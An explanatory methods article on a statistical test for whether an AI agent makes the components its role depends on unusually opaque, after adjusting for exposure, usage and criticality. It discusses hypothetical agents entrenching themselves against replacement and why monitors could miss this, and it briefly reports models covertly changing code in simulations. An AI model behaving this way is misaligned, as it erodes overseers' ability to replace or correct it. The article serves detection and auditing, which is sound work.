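# Testing whether opacity clusters around an AI agent's role: baselines and permutation tests that allow for exposure, usage and criticality

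## The question the test answers

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out work in many steps. It writes or edits code, runs it, checks the result and continues until the task is complete. Organisations now give agents ongoing jobs, which can include maintaining the data pipelines behind a billing system, managing configuration files and writing runbooks, the instructions staff follow when something breaks. After a year, the agent has shaped a good part of the workflow, and staff may find parts of it very hard to follow.

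A test for directed opacity checks statistically whether the parts of a workflow that make the agent difficult to replace are harder to follow than the rest, after allowing for the ordinary reasons some parts become more tangled than others. An unadjusted difference means very little because those reasons could produce it, but a difference that remains after adjustment calls for an explanation.

### How an agent becomes hard to replace

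An organisation may want to replace an agent because a rival model costs less, because it no longer trusts the agent, or because it wants people to do the work again. Whoever takes over must understand the work the agent leaves behind. If they cannot, the organisation can pay for a slow reconstruction, rewrite the work from scratch, or keep the agent, which is nearly always the cheapest option in the short term.

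This can happen without anyone planning it, as the staff who used to maintain the pipelines move to other jobs or fall out of practice. Each month the agent's knowledge of the system grows and theirs shrinks. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes the same process across a whole society. It gives five mechanisms by which people could get stuck with AI systems that serve them badly. One is dependency, where the systems become so embedded that society no longer functions without them. A historical parallel is the agricultural revolution, which persisted partly because people lost the skills of hunting and gathering.

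Opacity can make an agent harder to replace, depending on where in the workflow it sits. A component is any module, pipeline, configuration, runbook or other part of the workflow. Its opacity, Y, is how hard it is for a competent person who does not rely on the agent to understand and change it. An unreadable script that hands the agent its tasks, in a format no other system accepts, could stop people from replacing the agent, whereas one that sets the colours of a dashboard would only annoy them. The task script is a role component, meaning one on which the agent's continued use or replaceability depends. Role components have R = 1 and all others have R = 0.

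### Two explanations of the same pattern

Suppose an auditor scores the opacity of every component and finds that the role components are more opaque on average. This result can arise in two quite different ways.

Directed opacity is opacity that is higher at role components because they are role components. For example, an agent might write clear code for the dashboard and convoluted code for the task script, although both took the same work and matter equally to the business. The agent could have planned this, or training could have rewarded such habits without anyone noticing.

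Undirected opacity builds up for reasons unrelated to the agent's role. For example, a task script may grow convoluted because the agent has patched it 300 times, and any script patched that often would be about as convoluted. Complexity tends to build up in the components that involve the most work, use and risk. Role components are often among these, because an organisation comes to depend on an agent for the parts that are busy and important.

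Some invented figures show how far this can mislead. Suppose opacity is scored from 0 to 100, and heavily used components average 70 and lightly used ones 30, whatever their role. If three quarters of the role components are heavily used, but only one fifth of the others, the role components average 60 and the others 38, a gap of 22 points even though role itself makes no difference.

### Where the concern comes from

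The argument for taking directed opacity seriously goes back to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The half that Clarke examines concerns systems that pursue easily measured stand-ins for what people want. The other half concerns influence-seeking systems. A system that tends to gain and keep influence will, on the whole, end up with more of it, so such systems spread unless people notice them and remove them, even if nobody meant to build them. Christiano was describing a world that could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and in which influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving as intended, which is a far larger case than a billing system.

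Extending Christiano's argument from influence to opacity requires a further inference. An agent has influence in an organisation only while the organisation keeps it. If developers train new versions on records from long-running deployments, and deployments run longer where staff could not take over the work, training would reinforce the habits that made the work hard to take over along with those that made it good. This could happen without the agent planning it, though an agent that could plan might reach the same result faster.

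Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a related worry about its own systems. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) puts misalignment in high-stakes settings first among its threat models. Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. The threat is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, and so raise the risk of serious harm later. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives an example that bears directly on opacity, in which organisations use models to write a large amount of critical code and the models take advantage of this.

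Anthropic already works this way. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) adds that staff use the company's most capable model, then unreleased, to write software and automate other engineering tasks.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* from February 2026 included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations in this threat model. The April update excludes honest mistakes but keeps harm that follows as a side effect of a misaligned action, whether or not the harm was intended. This change helps define directed opacity, which similarly does not require intent but excludes clutter that would have built up anyway.

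Christiano and Anthropic state a concern, but they do not show that any agent has ever made the components around its role harder to understand. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the eight pathways to harm in the August report, which include sandbagging (holding back effort) on safety research, planting backdoors in code, poisoning training data, and running a hidden copy of a model inside the company. None of the eight involves an agent making the components around its role harder to understand, or otherwise making itself hard to remove. Anthropic argues that its list is sufficient, but the post calls this argument thin because it amounts to the company having thought as hard as it could. Directed opacity is therefore an extension of Anthropic's threat model, and a reader can accept the model without it.

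There is also some evidence against it. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, the model that the April update covers, Anthropic checked whether the training environments rewarded goals that reached beyond the task into the wider world, and whether gaining resources or influence would help a model score well. No environment rated highly, and a manual review of the highest-rated ones found nothing concerning. In the earlier February exercise, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 score the environments, and none that it managed to grade got more than 18 out of 100.

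That should make it seem less likely that training favours self-protective habits, but how much less likely is less clear. A Claude model graded the February environments, and screening environments one at a time can miss what a model learns from them in combination. Anthropic's list of possible sources of misalignment includes data that look harmless item by item but together teach a bad habit.

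However, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report that current models, acting as agents, sometimes covertly changed code in high-stakes simulations. These simulations were not deployments, and covertly changing code is different from making it unreadable.

Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk from "very low" in February and April to "low" in August. In its account of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents have no obvious connection with opacity.

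Outside scrutiny of the misalignment section has been light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data, but it covers how far AI speeds up AI research. Neither review included an inspection of the codebase for opacity around the models' role.

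Ordinary monitoring might well miss the pattern if it existed. Part of Anthropic's case for safety, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises it, is that a misaligned model would probably try something harmful many times, that many of the attempts would fall where monitors look, and that the monitors would catch at least one. This works for acts that look wrong on inspection. Vague function names, missing comments and extra layers of indirection do not look wrong, because programmers produce them every day. Only their distribution across hundreds of components could reveal directed opacity, and judging that distribution requires knowing what it would look like if opacity had no link to role.

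### From the question to a test

Anything that can raise opacity and also goes with being a role component is a confound. Three matter most, and together they make up Z:

- Exposure is how much of the agent's work a component has received. A pipeline that the agent has changed 300 times has more exposure than one it has changed twice.
- Usage is how much other components, people or traffic rely on a component. A login module that forty other modules call has high usage.
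- Criticality is how costly a component's failure would be. A payment script has high criticality if an hour's outage stops all sales, even if it runs only once a day.

A null model describes how the data would look if opacity had no link to role after accounting for the confounds. For example, heavily worked components could average 70 and lightly worked ones 30, regardless of role. The baseline is the opacity the null model predicts for the role components. In the invented figures above it is 60, because three quarters of the role components are heavily worked. If the auditor had found an average of 68, the excess to explain would be 8 points. The raw gap of 30 between role components and the others would be the wrong measure of that excess.

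An excess of 8 might still be due to chance. A permutation test checks this by randomly reassigning the role labels many times, consistent with the null model, and counting how often the result is as extreme as the real one. For example, an analyst shuffles the labels among the heavily worked components and, separately, among the lightly worked ones, recomputes the excess, and repeats this a thousand times.

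The shuffling is fair only among exchangeable components, meaning those whose labels could be swapped under the null model without changing the probability of the data. Two pipelines are exchangeable, even if only one is a role component, when they have the same number of changes and dependents, would do the same harm if they failed, and don't differ in any other relevant way. Shuffling labels between a pipeline with 300 changes and a colour script with two would bring back the mistake the baseline was meant to remove, because these components are not exchangeable.

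The p-value is the probability, if the null model holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If about 20 of 1,000 shuffles give an excess of 8 points or more, the p-value is about 0.02. This does not mean the null model has a 2% chance of being true, although people often misread it that way.

The null hypothesis, in words, is that among components with the same exposure, usage and criticality, learning which ones are role components gives no further information about how opaque they are. In symbols:

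Y ⫫ R | Z

The sign ⫫ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Written out in probabilities, the hypothesis is

P(Y ≤ y | R = 1, Z = z) = P(Y ≤ y | R = 0, Z = z)

for every opacity score y and every level z of the confounds at which both role and other components exist. Where only role components exist there is nothing to compare them with, and the data cannot settle the matter.

Without the condition "given Z", the hypothesis would be Y ⫫ R, which is false in the invented system above even though nothing directed is happening there. A test of Y ⫫ R would flag nearly every busy agent. Even with the condition, rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that role components are more opaque than the measured confounds account for, which is not enough to show an aim.

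The permutation test also requires a slightly stronger assumption than the formula states. The formula describes each component separately, but shuffling treats a whole set of components as interchangeable. Modules copied from the same template resemble one another, so if the role components all come from one template, free shuffling will underestimate how often chance would produce the excess.

No published study appears to have run this test on a deployed agent, so whether its methods carry over to an agent's work is still a matter of argument. The methods come from fields that have faced the same problem under other names. Statisticians supply permutation tests and the theory of conditional independence. Geneticists test whether a set of genes stands out after allowing for features such as gene length, and ecologists compare real communities of species with randomised ones. Accountants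 estimate how much of a company's reported figures its ordinary business explains, then study the remainder. Software engineers have spent decades measuring which code is hard to change.

The procedure runs in this order:

1. List the components, score the opacity of each without knowing its role, and label the role components without knowing the scores.
2. Measure exposure, usage and criticality, and decide which factors to adjust for. Some apparent confounds are themselves results of directed opacity, and adjusting for those would hide it.
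3. Build the baseline from the confounds, and check for overlap, the presence of both role and other components at the same level of the confounds.
4. Compute the excess opacity of the role components over the baseline.
5. Shuffle the role labels within each stratum, a group of components with similar confounds, and obtain the p-value.
6. Repeat the shuffling in a way that allows for components that resemble their neighbours.
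7. Compare the agent's work with similar work by people or by other agents.
8. Run the whole procedure on data with a known answer, to learn how often it reports directed opacity where there is none and how often it finds directed opacity of a given size.
9. Read the result in the light of those error rates.

The analyst should fix the choices in steps 1 to 7 before seeing how the real role components score against the baseline. There are many defensible ways to measure opacity and group components, and an analyst who tries enough of them will eventually find a combination that gives a small p-value.

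## Defining components, opacity scores and role labels

Before running the test, the analyst has to decide what counts as one component, how to score its opacity and which components get the role label. A careless choice on any of these can create a false excess of opacity around the agent's role or hide a real one.

The example is an invented billing system with 400 components. It has 40 role components, 30 of them heavily used, and 360 others, 72 of them heavily used. It uses the earlier invented opacity figures, so the role components average 60 and the others 38, even though nothing directs opacity toward the role.

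### What counts as one component

The smallest candidate for a component is the function, a named block of code that does one job. Functions are easy to score, but much of what makes software hard to follow is how functions call one another, and a runbook has no functions. Files are more practical because version control, which stores the code's history, records which files each change touched, and runbooks, prompts and configurations are usually files too. A service, a program that runs on its own and answers requests from other programs, is closer to what an organisation would replace in one go, but a single service often mixes role components with others. Treating the whole workflow as one component would leave nothing to compare it with.

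Merging components discards evidence. Suppose the invented system consists of 12 services and the analyst labels two of them as role services. Two labels can be placed on 12 services in 66 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 1 in 66, or about 0.015, even if those two services are the most opaque. Shuffling within strata leaves fewer arrangements and raises that minimum.

Splitting a component can create an excess where none existed. Suppose one of the 40 role components is a task script that scores 90, and the analyst splits it into its ten functions, each of which also scores 90. The system now has 409 components, 49 of them role components, and the role average has risen from 60 to 65.5 even though the code is unchanged.

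Such rules can change a study's results. In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted 406 components from 29 open-source repositories, each a piece of code that binds a prompt to the tools a model may call. They then removed 138 stubs with a median length of one line, dropped everything else under 50 lines, capped each repository at 20 components and deleted five faulty entries, which left 118. When they repeated the analysis with six different minimum lengths, the number of components ranged from 86 to 180. Their best metric's correlation with maintenance effort stayed between 0.35 and 0.45, but the correlation for another metric, the share of a prompt's instructions that are conditional, ranged from 0.06 to 0.31. An analyst who chose the minimum length after seeing the results could have reported either 0.06 or 0.31. A minimum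 length would also be a mistake in a test for directed opacity, because a three-line configuration file can be a role component.

The agent may have drawn the component boundaries itself. It could spread one task over fifteen short, simple files, and a newcomer would have to trace the task through all of them. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) describes experiments in which programmers changed equivalent Java programs. The time they took depended on how many functions they had to trace, not on the depth of the program's hierarchy.

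A sensible rule is to define a component as the smallest piece that a new maintainer would take over and change as a unit. This will usually be a file, or a few files that change together in the version history. The same rule has to apply to role components and all others.

### Scoring code by its branches

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of linearly independent paths through a piece of code, meaning the fewest paths that can be combined to produce all the others. In ordinary code, this equals one plus the number of decisions.

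Cognitive complexity is a newer metric designed to measure how hard code is to understand. The score starts at zero and rises by one for each break in the straight-line flow, plus one for each level of nesting around that break. A run of the same logical operator, such as "or", also adds one.

This invented function decides whether a billing task goes to the agent:

```python
def route(task):
    if task.ready:
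        if task.region == "EU":
            if task.amount > 1000 or task.flagged:
                return "agent"
    return "queue"
```

| Part of the code | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0 |
| `if task.ready` | 1 | 1 |
| `if task.region == "EU"` | 1 | 2 |
| `if task.amount > 1000` | 1 | 3 |
| `or` | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

The next version does exactly the same thing without the nesting:

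```python
def route(task):
    if not task.ready:
        return "queue"
    if task.region != "EU":
        return "queue"
    if task.amount > 1000 or task.flagged:
        return "agent"
    return "queue"
```

Its cyclomatic complexity is still 5, but its cognitive complexity falls to 4, because none of the three conditions sits inside another.

Even a hand count like this depends on conventions. In *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class*, Stavtsev and Bugayenko (2024) used a tool that adds a point for each "and" or "or". A tool that ignored them would score both versions 4. In *Evaluation of Software Product Quality Metrics*, Molnar, Neamtu and Motogna (2020) warn that different tools give different values for nominally the same metric, so the analyst should choose the tool and its version in advance.

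*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets from earlier studies. Snippets with higher cognitive complexity took longer to understand, and readers rated them as harder. This is better support than most code metrics have, but the results may not hold for whole pipelines, and a plain correlation doesn't show how much of the effect comes from snippet length.

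Neither metric takes account of names or comments. If the agent renamed `route` to `f2` and `task.flagged` to `t.x`, a newcomer would struggle more, but neither score would change. One of the metrics that Molnar and colleagues computed measures the share of expected comments that are missing, but not what the comments contain, so "does the processing" would count as much as a useful explanation.

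### Ratings and timed changes

People can judge names and comments. The analyst could ask three programmers who don't use the agent to rate how hard each component would be to understand and change, then average the ratings. At 15 minutes per reading, the three raters would need 300 hours in total for the 400 invented components. But raters tend to mark down unfamiliar styles, and an agent may have a consistent style. They can also miss problems that appear only when someone changes the code, such as a report three files away that breaks if a column moves.

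A timed task comes closer to the definition of opacity. A programmer who has never worked on the component makes a standard change to it, such as adding one field to the data it passes on, without consulting the agent. Timing stops when the change passes checks that someone else wrote beforehand. For a runbook, the programmer might add a step for a second payment provider, and a colleague would then test the instructions by following them.

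In the invented system, the opacity score is the percentage of a two-hour limit that the change takes, so a 72-minute change scores 60. Anything unfinished scores 100. The changes take about 320 hours over all 400 components, hardly more than the ratings would, but designing 400 changes of comparable size is a large job. Programmers differ in speed and get faster as they learn the system, so each should work on a random mix of components in a random order. Because of the limit, a three-hour change and a three-week change both score 100, and one change tests only the part of the component that it touches.

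Ratings and timings of code understanding may not agree. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* found that researchers measure understanding in many ways, and that nobody knows how these measures relate to one another. The analyst should name one measure as the main one and use the rest as checks.

When timing every component is impractical, an analyst can compromise by timing a sample and checking whether an easily computed metric predicts the results. The check must be run separately on role components and other components. If an agent wrote code with few branches but meaningless names around its own role, a metric based on branching would underestimate opacity where the analyst most needs accurate scores.

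### Opacity outside the code

Some of what a successor needs to know is not in the code. Suppose the agent restarts a stuck export job every Monday and has never written this down. There is no text to score, and a list of components compiled from files will omit the procedure. To include such procedures, the analyst can go through the agent's activity logs, list every action it repeats, and enter each undocumented procedure as a component. The analyst can then score this one with a timed task in which someone has to get the export running again without help.

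Prompts are easier to find, but they are often left out because standard tools measure only code. Xu and colleagues built a tool that measures both. In one component of MetaGPT, a framework for building agents, it counted 57 branches in the code and seven conditional instructions in the prompts, so a code metric would have missed about a ninth of the decisions. Their prompt metrics were still associated with maintenance effort after controlling for code length and their chosen code metric.

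Stored memory is harder to score. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and after a year those notes may hold the reasons behind hundreds of decisions. The tool from Xu and colleagues counts how many distinct stores of memory a component's code manages, but it analyses the application without running it, so it doesn't measure what has accumulated in those stores. An agent could write clean code, keep all the explanations in its notes, and score well on every metric described so far. A timed task would reveal the problem, as long as the programmer works without the notes.

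### The problem of size

Longer components score higher on almost every count-based metric. Across 862,517 Java classes (bundles of data and the functions that work on it), Stavtsev and Bugayenko found a correlation of 0.79 between total cyclomatic complexity and the number of functions. If role components happen to be long, a metric that mostly tracks length will make them look opaque.

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to show that complex classes contain more faults. El Emam and colleagues illustrate it with an invented set of 220 classes, half of them highly coupled, meaning closely tied to other classes. Of the 110 highly coupled classes, 91 are faulty, compared with 19 of the other 110, so the odds of a fault are 22.9 times as high for highly coupled classes. But most of the highly coupled classes are also large. Regardless of coupling, 10 in 11 large classes are faulty,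 compared with 1 in 11 small ones.

They then tested real data from 174 C++ classes in a telecommunications framework, 70 of which had caused failures in use. Five metrics were each associated with faults on their own, but none were once the model included the number of lines. One of the five counts the functions a class can trigger, both its own and those it calls. Before the adjustment, a rise of one standard deviation in that count was associated with 1.84 times the odds of a fault. After the adjustment, the figure was 0.73, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The journal version by El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001), under the same title, made the finding well known. It came from one system, though, and a weak association can easily lose significance in a sample of 174 classes.

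*Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"* (Evanco, 2003) objected that size is not a true confound, because it does not come causally before the other metrics. A model that includes both size and another metric also does not necessarily make sense. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (Lopes and Ossher, 2015) explains that programmers usually cannot increase coupling without adding lines, so an estimate of the effect of raising coupling at a fixed length describes a change that rarely occurs. On this view, a model should include only the metric or size, whichever predicts better.

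The objection is a good one against anyone trying to predict what a code change will do. It is weaker against asking whether a metric carries any information that a line count does not, which an analyst has to ask before trusting an opacity score.

Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) re-examined the issue in 23 Java systems with about 11,400 classes in *Does class size matter?*. They tested whether size mediates the link between each metric and the number of defects, meaning whether the link runs through size. The results varied by system. They were most consistent for coupling, where mediation was found in 13 of the 23 systems. The researchers recommend checking the effect of size in one's own data instead of assuming it.

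Part of this apparent retreat from El Emam's result comes from how Tahir and colleagues defined mediation. They counted it only where some direct link between a metric and defects remained after they allowed for size. In Mylyn, one of their systems, the number of functions a class can set off was clearly linked with defects, but almost all of that link ran through size, leaving a direct link close to zero. They recorded this as no mediation, although El Emam and colleagues had reported exactly this pattern. Their tally therefore understates how often size accounts for a metric's apparent success.

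Xu and colleagues applied the same filter to 52 metrics for software built around language models, and only ten passed. The average correlation between cyclomatic complexity and maintenance effort fell from 0.39 to 0.06 once they allowed for code length, but the correlation for the number of places where the code calls a language model stayed at 0.38. Metrics that count distinct things, such as prompt templates or memory stores, generally held up better than metrics that grow with every added line.

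Using these surviving metrics to score the opacity of an agent's work could build exposure, one of the confounds, into the outcome. Xu and colleagues measured maintenance effort from the commit history, using repeated bug fixes, months with activity and number of contributors. Those figures are close to exposure, so a metric that predicts them may be measuring how much work a component has received.

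Dividing a score by the number of lines does not reliably correct for length, because Lopes and Ossher found in about 30,900 Java projects that some properties of code grow faster or more slowly than the program does. It would also hide real differences in opacity, since a 3,000-line script is harder to take over than a 300-line one, and an agent could make a component opaque simply by padding it. It is better to record length in its own column and check that the chosen score tracks the timed task among components of similar length. Whether the baseline should then adjust for length, which partly results from the agent's own work, is a question about confounds.

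### Labelling the role components

The analyst should assign role labels by considering what would happen if the agent were replaced. They write down a scenario, such as switching the agent off at the end of the month and giving its work to a rival model, then label each component R = 1 if it would have to change for the work to continue and R = 0 if it would not. The difficulty of the change doesn't affect the label. The task script gets R = 1 because it hands out work in a format that only this agent accepts. A one-line setting with the agent's login also gets R = 1, although anyone could replace it in a minute. A tangled tax calculation that would run unchanged after the switch gets R = 0, even if the agent wrote all of it.

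If nobody can follow the tax calculation, the agent is harder to replace, because somebody will have to maintain it. The last label leaves this out because otherwise every opaque component would count as a role component, and there would be nothing left to test. With this narrower label, an agent could make everything it touches equally hard to follow and produce no difference between role components and the rest. Only a comparison with other people's or other agents' work could reveal that.

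The most tempting bad criterion is "only the agent understands it". If the 400 opacity scores were random, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a manager labelled the 40 components that nobody but the agent could follow, those components would have roughly the 40 highest scores. They would average about 95 and the others about 45. Almost no shuffle would match that 50-point gap, so the test would give overwhelming evidence of directed opacity even though the scores were random. Even if 30 of the labels were sound and only ten came from the top of the scale, the gap would still be about 12 points. Criteria such as "staff would struggle to take this over" or "replacing this would take months" have the same flaw in a milder form.

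Factual questions are safer, because someone can answer them without reading the component's contents:

- Does the component hold the agent's credentials, or call the agent directly?
- Does it exchange work with the agent in a format that nothing else uses?
- Does it store prompts, tools or memory that serve only this agent?
- Does it measure the agent's performance, or decide which tasks it receives?

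A yes to any of these gives R = 1. Two people should answer separately, using access lists and maps of which component calls which, and a third should settle their disagreements. None of them should have seen the opacity scores, and ideally none has worked on the code, since a maintainer already knows which parts are hard to understand. The agent should have no part in the labelling. If the organisation has a test copy of the system, it can also switch the agent off there and record what stops working, though this will probably miss a job that runs once a year.

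Raters should also score opacity without knowing the role labels, because a programmer who knows that a component protects the agent's position may look harder for faults in it. This bias can't affect an automatic metric and should have little effect on timings if the checks are prepared beforehand, but it can affect ratings. The analyst can replace the agent's name with a neutral word throughout the code and mix the components together, although a call to a language model is hard to disguise. After scoring, each rater should guess which components were role components and explain why. If the guesses beat chance, the disguise may have failed, or the raters may have correctly assumed that the worst code protected the agent's position. Their explanations can help the analyst tell which happened.

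## How exposure, usage and criticality produce opacity without any aim

The invented `route` function, which decides whether a billing task goes to the agent, scored 5 for cyclomatic complexity and 4 for cognitive complexity in its tidier version. Suppose the agent then makes three changes to it over a few months, each for a good reason:

- The company starts selling in Norway and wants Norwegian tasks treated like EU ones.
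- An old export script has always sent amounts in cents, so nearly all its tasks exceeded the limit of 1,000 and went to the agent. Nobody planned this, but the finance team's month-end report came to rely on the agent having checked them. When the agent corrects the unit, the report breaks, so the agent adds a special case for the old export.
- A retried refund pays a customer twice, so the agent adds a check that keeps retried refunds in the queue.

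```python
def route(task):
    if not task.ready:
        return "queue"
    if task.region != "EU" and task.region != "NO":
        return "queue"
    if task.kind == "refund" and task.retries > 0:
        return "queue"
    if task.amount > 1000 or task.flagged:
        return "agent"
    if task.source == "old_export":
        return "agent"
    return "queue"
```

The function now scores 9 and 8. A newcomer can't tell from the code why the old export gets special treatment, or what would break without it. `route` is a role component and has become more opaque, but none of the three changes was made to keep the agent in its job. The Norwegian rule is the ordinary result of working on a component (exposure), the export rule protects someone who relies on it (usage), and the refund check exists because a failure cost money (criticality).

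A rough model, invented for illustration, shows how the three combine:

opacity gained = n × (a − c)

n is the number of changes, a is the average number of opacity points that a change adds, and c is the average number that clean-up removes per change. Exposure raises n. Usage raises a, because each change has to keep old behaviour working. Criticality raises a because it brings extra checks, and lowers c because people avoid rewriting code that could do damage. If a is 0.20 and c is 0.15, a component with 300 changes gains 15 points and one with two changes gains 0.1 points.

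### Exposure

Software engineers have argued since the 1970s that changes add complexity. Manny Lehman's law of increasing complexity holds that a program grows more complex as it evolves "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". In the rough model, a exceeds c unless somebody does this clean-up, and usually nobody has asked for it. A request to support Norway is complete when Norwegian tasks go to the right place, and the quickest way to do that is to add a condition to a function that already works.

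Evidence for the law is mixed. Most of the early empirical work supported it, but *Opportunities and Challenges Applying Functional Data Analysis* cautions that this work was based mainly on closed-source software and often covered only one or a few systems. Darcy and colleagues later followed 108 fairly small open-source projects. According to *Research trends in structural software complexity* (Mens, 2016), complexity stayed flat in 53 of them, rose in 38 and fell in 17. Most of the flat projects had not grown, which is roughly consistent with the law, but 11 of the 17 that became simpler did so while growing. So c can exceed a, and a baseline should not assume that every change makes a component worse.

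Clean-up can also move complexity elsewhere. In three Java projects that Mens describes, developers who simplified individual functions and classes pushed the complexity up to packages, the groups that classes belong to. A tidied task script might therefore score lower while the connections around it become harder to trace.

Written procedures grow too. *The Secret Life of a Process Description* (2014) tracks 604 versions of the V-Modell, a German standard for running development projects, as it grew from about 850 entities to more than 1,000. More entities don't necessarily make a procedure harder to follow, since a longer runbook can be clearer than a terse one.

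The most direct evidence for agents comes from a controlled test, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight steps. An agent builds a program for the first step and extends its own code at each later step, without seeing the earlier conversation or the tests. The early steps of one problem are to build a code search tool for Python files, add support for JavaScript and C++, and then add search by code structure.

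The researchers measured how far complexity collects in a few functions, which they call structural erosion. Each function f gets a mass that combines its cyclomatic complexity, CC, with its number of lines, SLOC:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with CC above 10. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines and CC 16, and ten functions of 16 lines and CC 2. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 8 each, so erosion is 160 / 240, or 0.67.

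Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 replaced a standard routine for reading command-line options with a hand-written loop in which each of seven options had its own pair of near-identical branches. The main function grew from 38 lines to 240.

None of these programs contained anything that kept the agent employed, so opacity had no role components to cluster around. Whatever caused the erosion, it was not aimed at protecting the agent's role.

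Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python repositories, where erosion rose in 53%. They report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the steps differ in size. An agent's step adds a whole feature, while a commit (a saved set of changes) in a mature project may alter three lines. The comparison of 77% with 53% is less affected by this problem, though it still compares new programs with established ones.

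Erosion depended heavily on the model and its instructions. It averaged 0.49 for GPT 5.5 and 0.76 for Opus 4.7. Telling GPT 5.5 to avoid a list of wordy and over-engineered patterns lowered its average to 0.21, although code written under such prompts generally still deteriorated from step to step. If an organisation changed models or rewrote the agent's instructions halfway through the year, 100 changes made before the switch may not have caused the same amount of erosion as 100 made after it.

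### Complexity in projects that adopted agents

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, looked for the same effect in real projects. They used a collection of GitHub repositories linked to pull requests written by agents (proposed sets of changes that a maintainer can accept or refuse). They counted a repository as adopting an agent in the month of its first such request. Each had to have at least ten stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, and ten agent pull requests.

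The researchers split the adopters into 401 agent-first and 117 IDE-first repositories (an IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with programming tools built in). The agent-first repositories showed no trace of AI tools built into code editors, while the IDE-first ones had used such tools before their first agent pull request. The researchers compared each group with repositories that had not adopted agents but had the same main programming language, similar past activity and the same history with AI editor tools. The agent-first group had 606 controls and the IDE-first group only 73.

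The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among controls. If complexity goes from 1,000 to 1,500 in an adopting repository and from 1,000 to 1,100 in its controls, the estimated effect is a rise of about 36% (1.5 / 1.1). The design is staggered because repositories adopted in different months, so late adopters also served as controls for early ones until they adopted themselves.

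The calculation has two stages. The researchers first fit a model using only the months in which a repository had no agent:

ln C = repository effect + month effect + effects of size, age, contributors, stars and issues

C is the repository's total cognitive complexity. The repository effect accounts for whatever stays constant about a project, such as its subject, and the month effect accounts for whatever affects all projects at once. The paper then uses the model to predict C for the months after adoption and averages the gap between the real values and the predictions. An average gap of β on the log scale is a change of 100 × (e^β − 1) per cent, so the agent-first estimate for complexity, β = 0.299, is a rise of 35%.

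| Outcome | Agent-first | IDE-first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Duplicated lines | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |
| Comment density | +4% (not significant) | +22% |

Static-analysis warnings come from a tool that scans code for likely problems without running it. The 19% rise among IDE-first repositories is less certain than the 18% beside it. Its standard error is more than twice as large, and the data are consistent with anything from a 5% fall to a 49% rise. The two estimates for complexity are both significant and their ranges overlap widely, so there is no good reason to think agents did more harm in one group than the other.

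The increase in complexity lasted. In agent-first repositories it grew from 21% in the month of adoption to about 49% five months later. In IDE-first repositories complexity rose although the amount of new code did not, which suggests that the agents' code was itself more tangled.

That last inference is shaky because the researchers found isolated significant differences between adopters and controls before adoption, in both warnings and complexity. Among IDE-first repositories, complexity was already elevated two months before the first agent pull request, so those pull requests can't have caused the early rise. Perhaps the editor tools had already started it, or developers had used agents earlier without leaving a trace. The researchers judge the differences too scattered to show a clear prior trend, but they call them concerning. The IDE-first estimate also has only 73 controls, so it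 deserves much less weight than the agent-first one.

An earlier study by an overlapping team had similar results. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) covers 806 repositories that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and reports that complexity rose by 42% and warnings by 30%. The effects were larger in repositories where the people who had set up Cursor made at least 80% of the commits. Exposure should produce a dose-response relationship, and this is the closest either study comes to showing one.

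*Speed at the Cost of Quality* uses a second model to test how much of this is due to there being more code. When the model controls for codebase size, the effect on warnings disappears and the effect on complexity drops from 42% to 9%. But the model also controls for each repository's complexity in the previous month, so the 9% leaves out whatever had built up by then. The drop therefore overstates how much size explains.

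Both studies measured whole repositories. They give good reason to expect opacity where agents work a lot, but an auditor can't apply the 35% to a task script. The auditor has to use the organisation's own records to estimate the relation between changes and opacity across components.

### Evidence that agents also tidy up

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran static-analysis tools on the code before and after each of 302,600 commits by AI coding assistants in 6,299 GitHub repositories. The commits introduced 432,748 code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain, and removed 439,817, so by this measure they left the code very slightly cleaner. About 9% of commits introduced an issue of any kind, and 22.7% of the tracked issues remained in the latest version.

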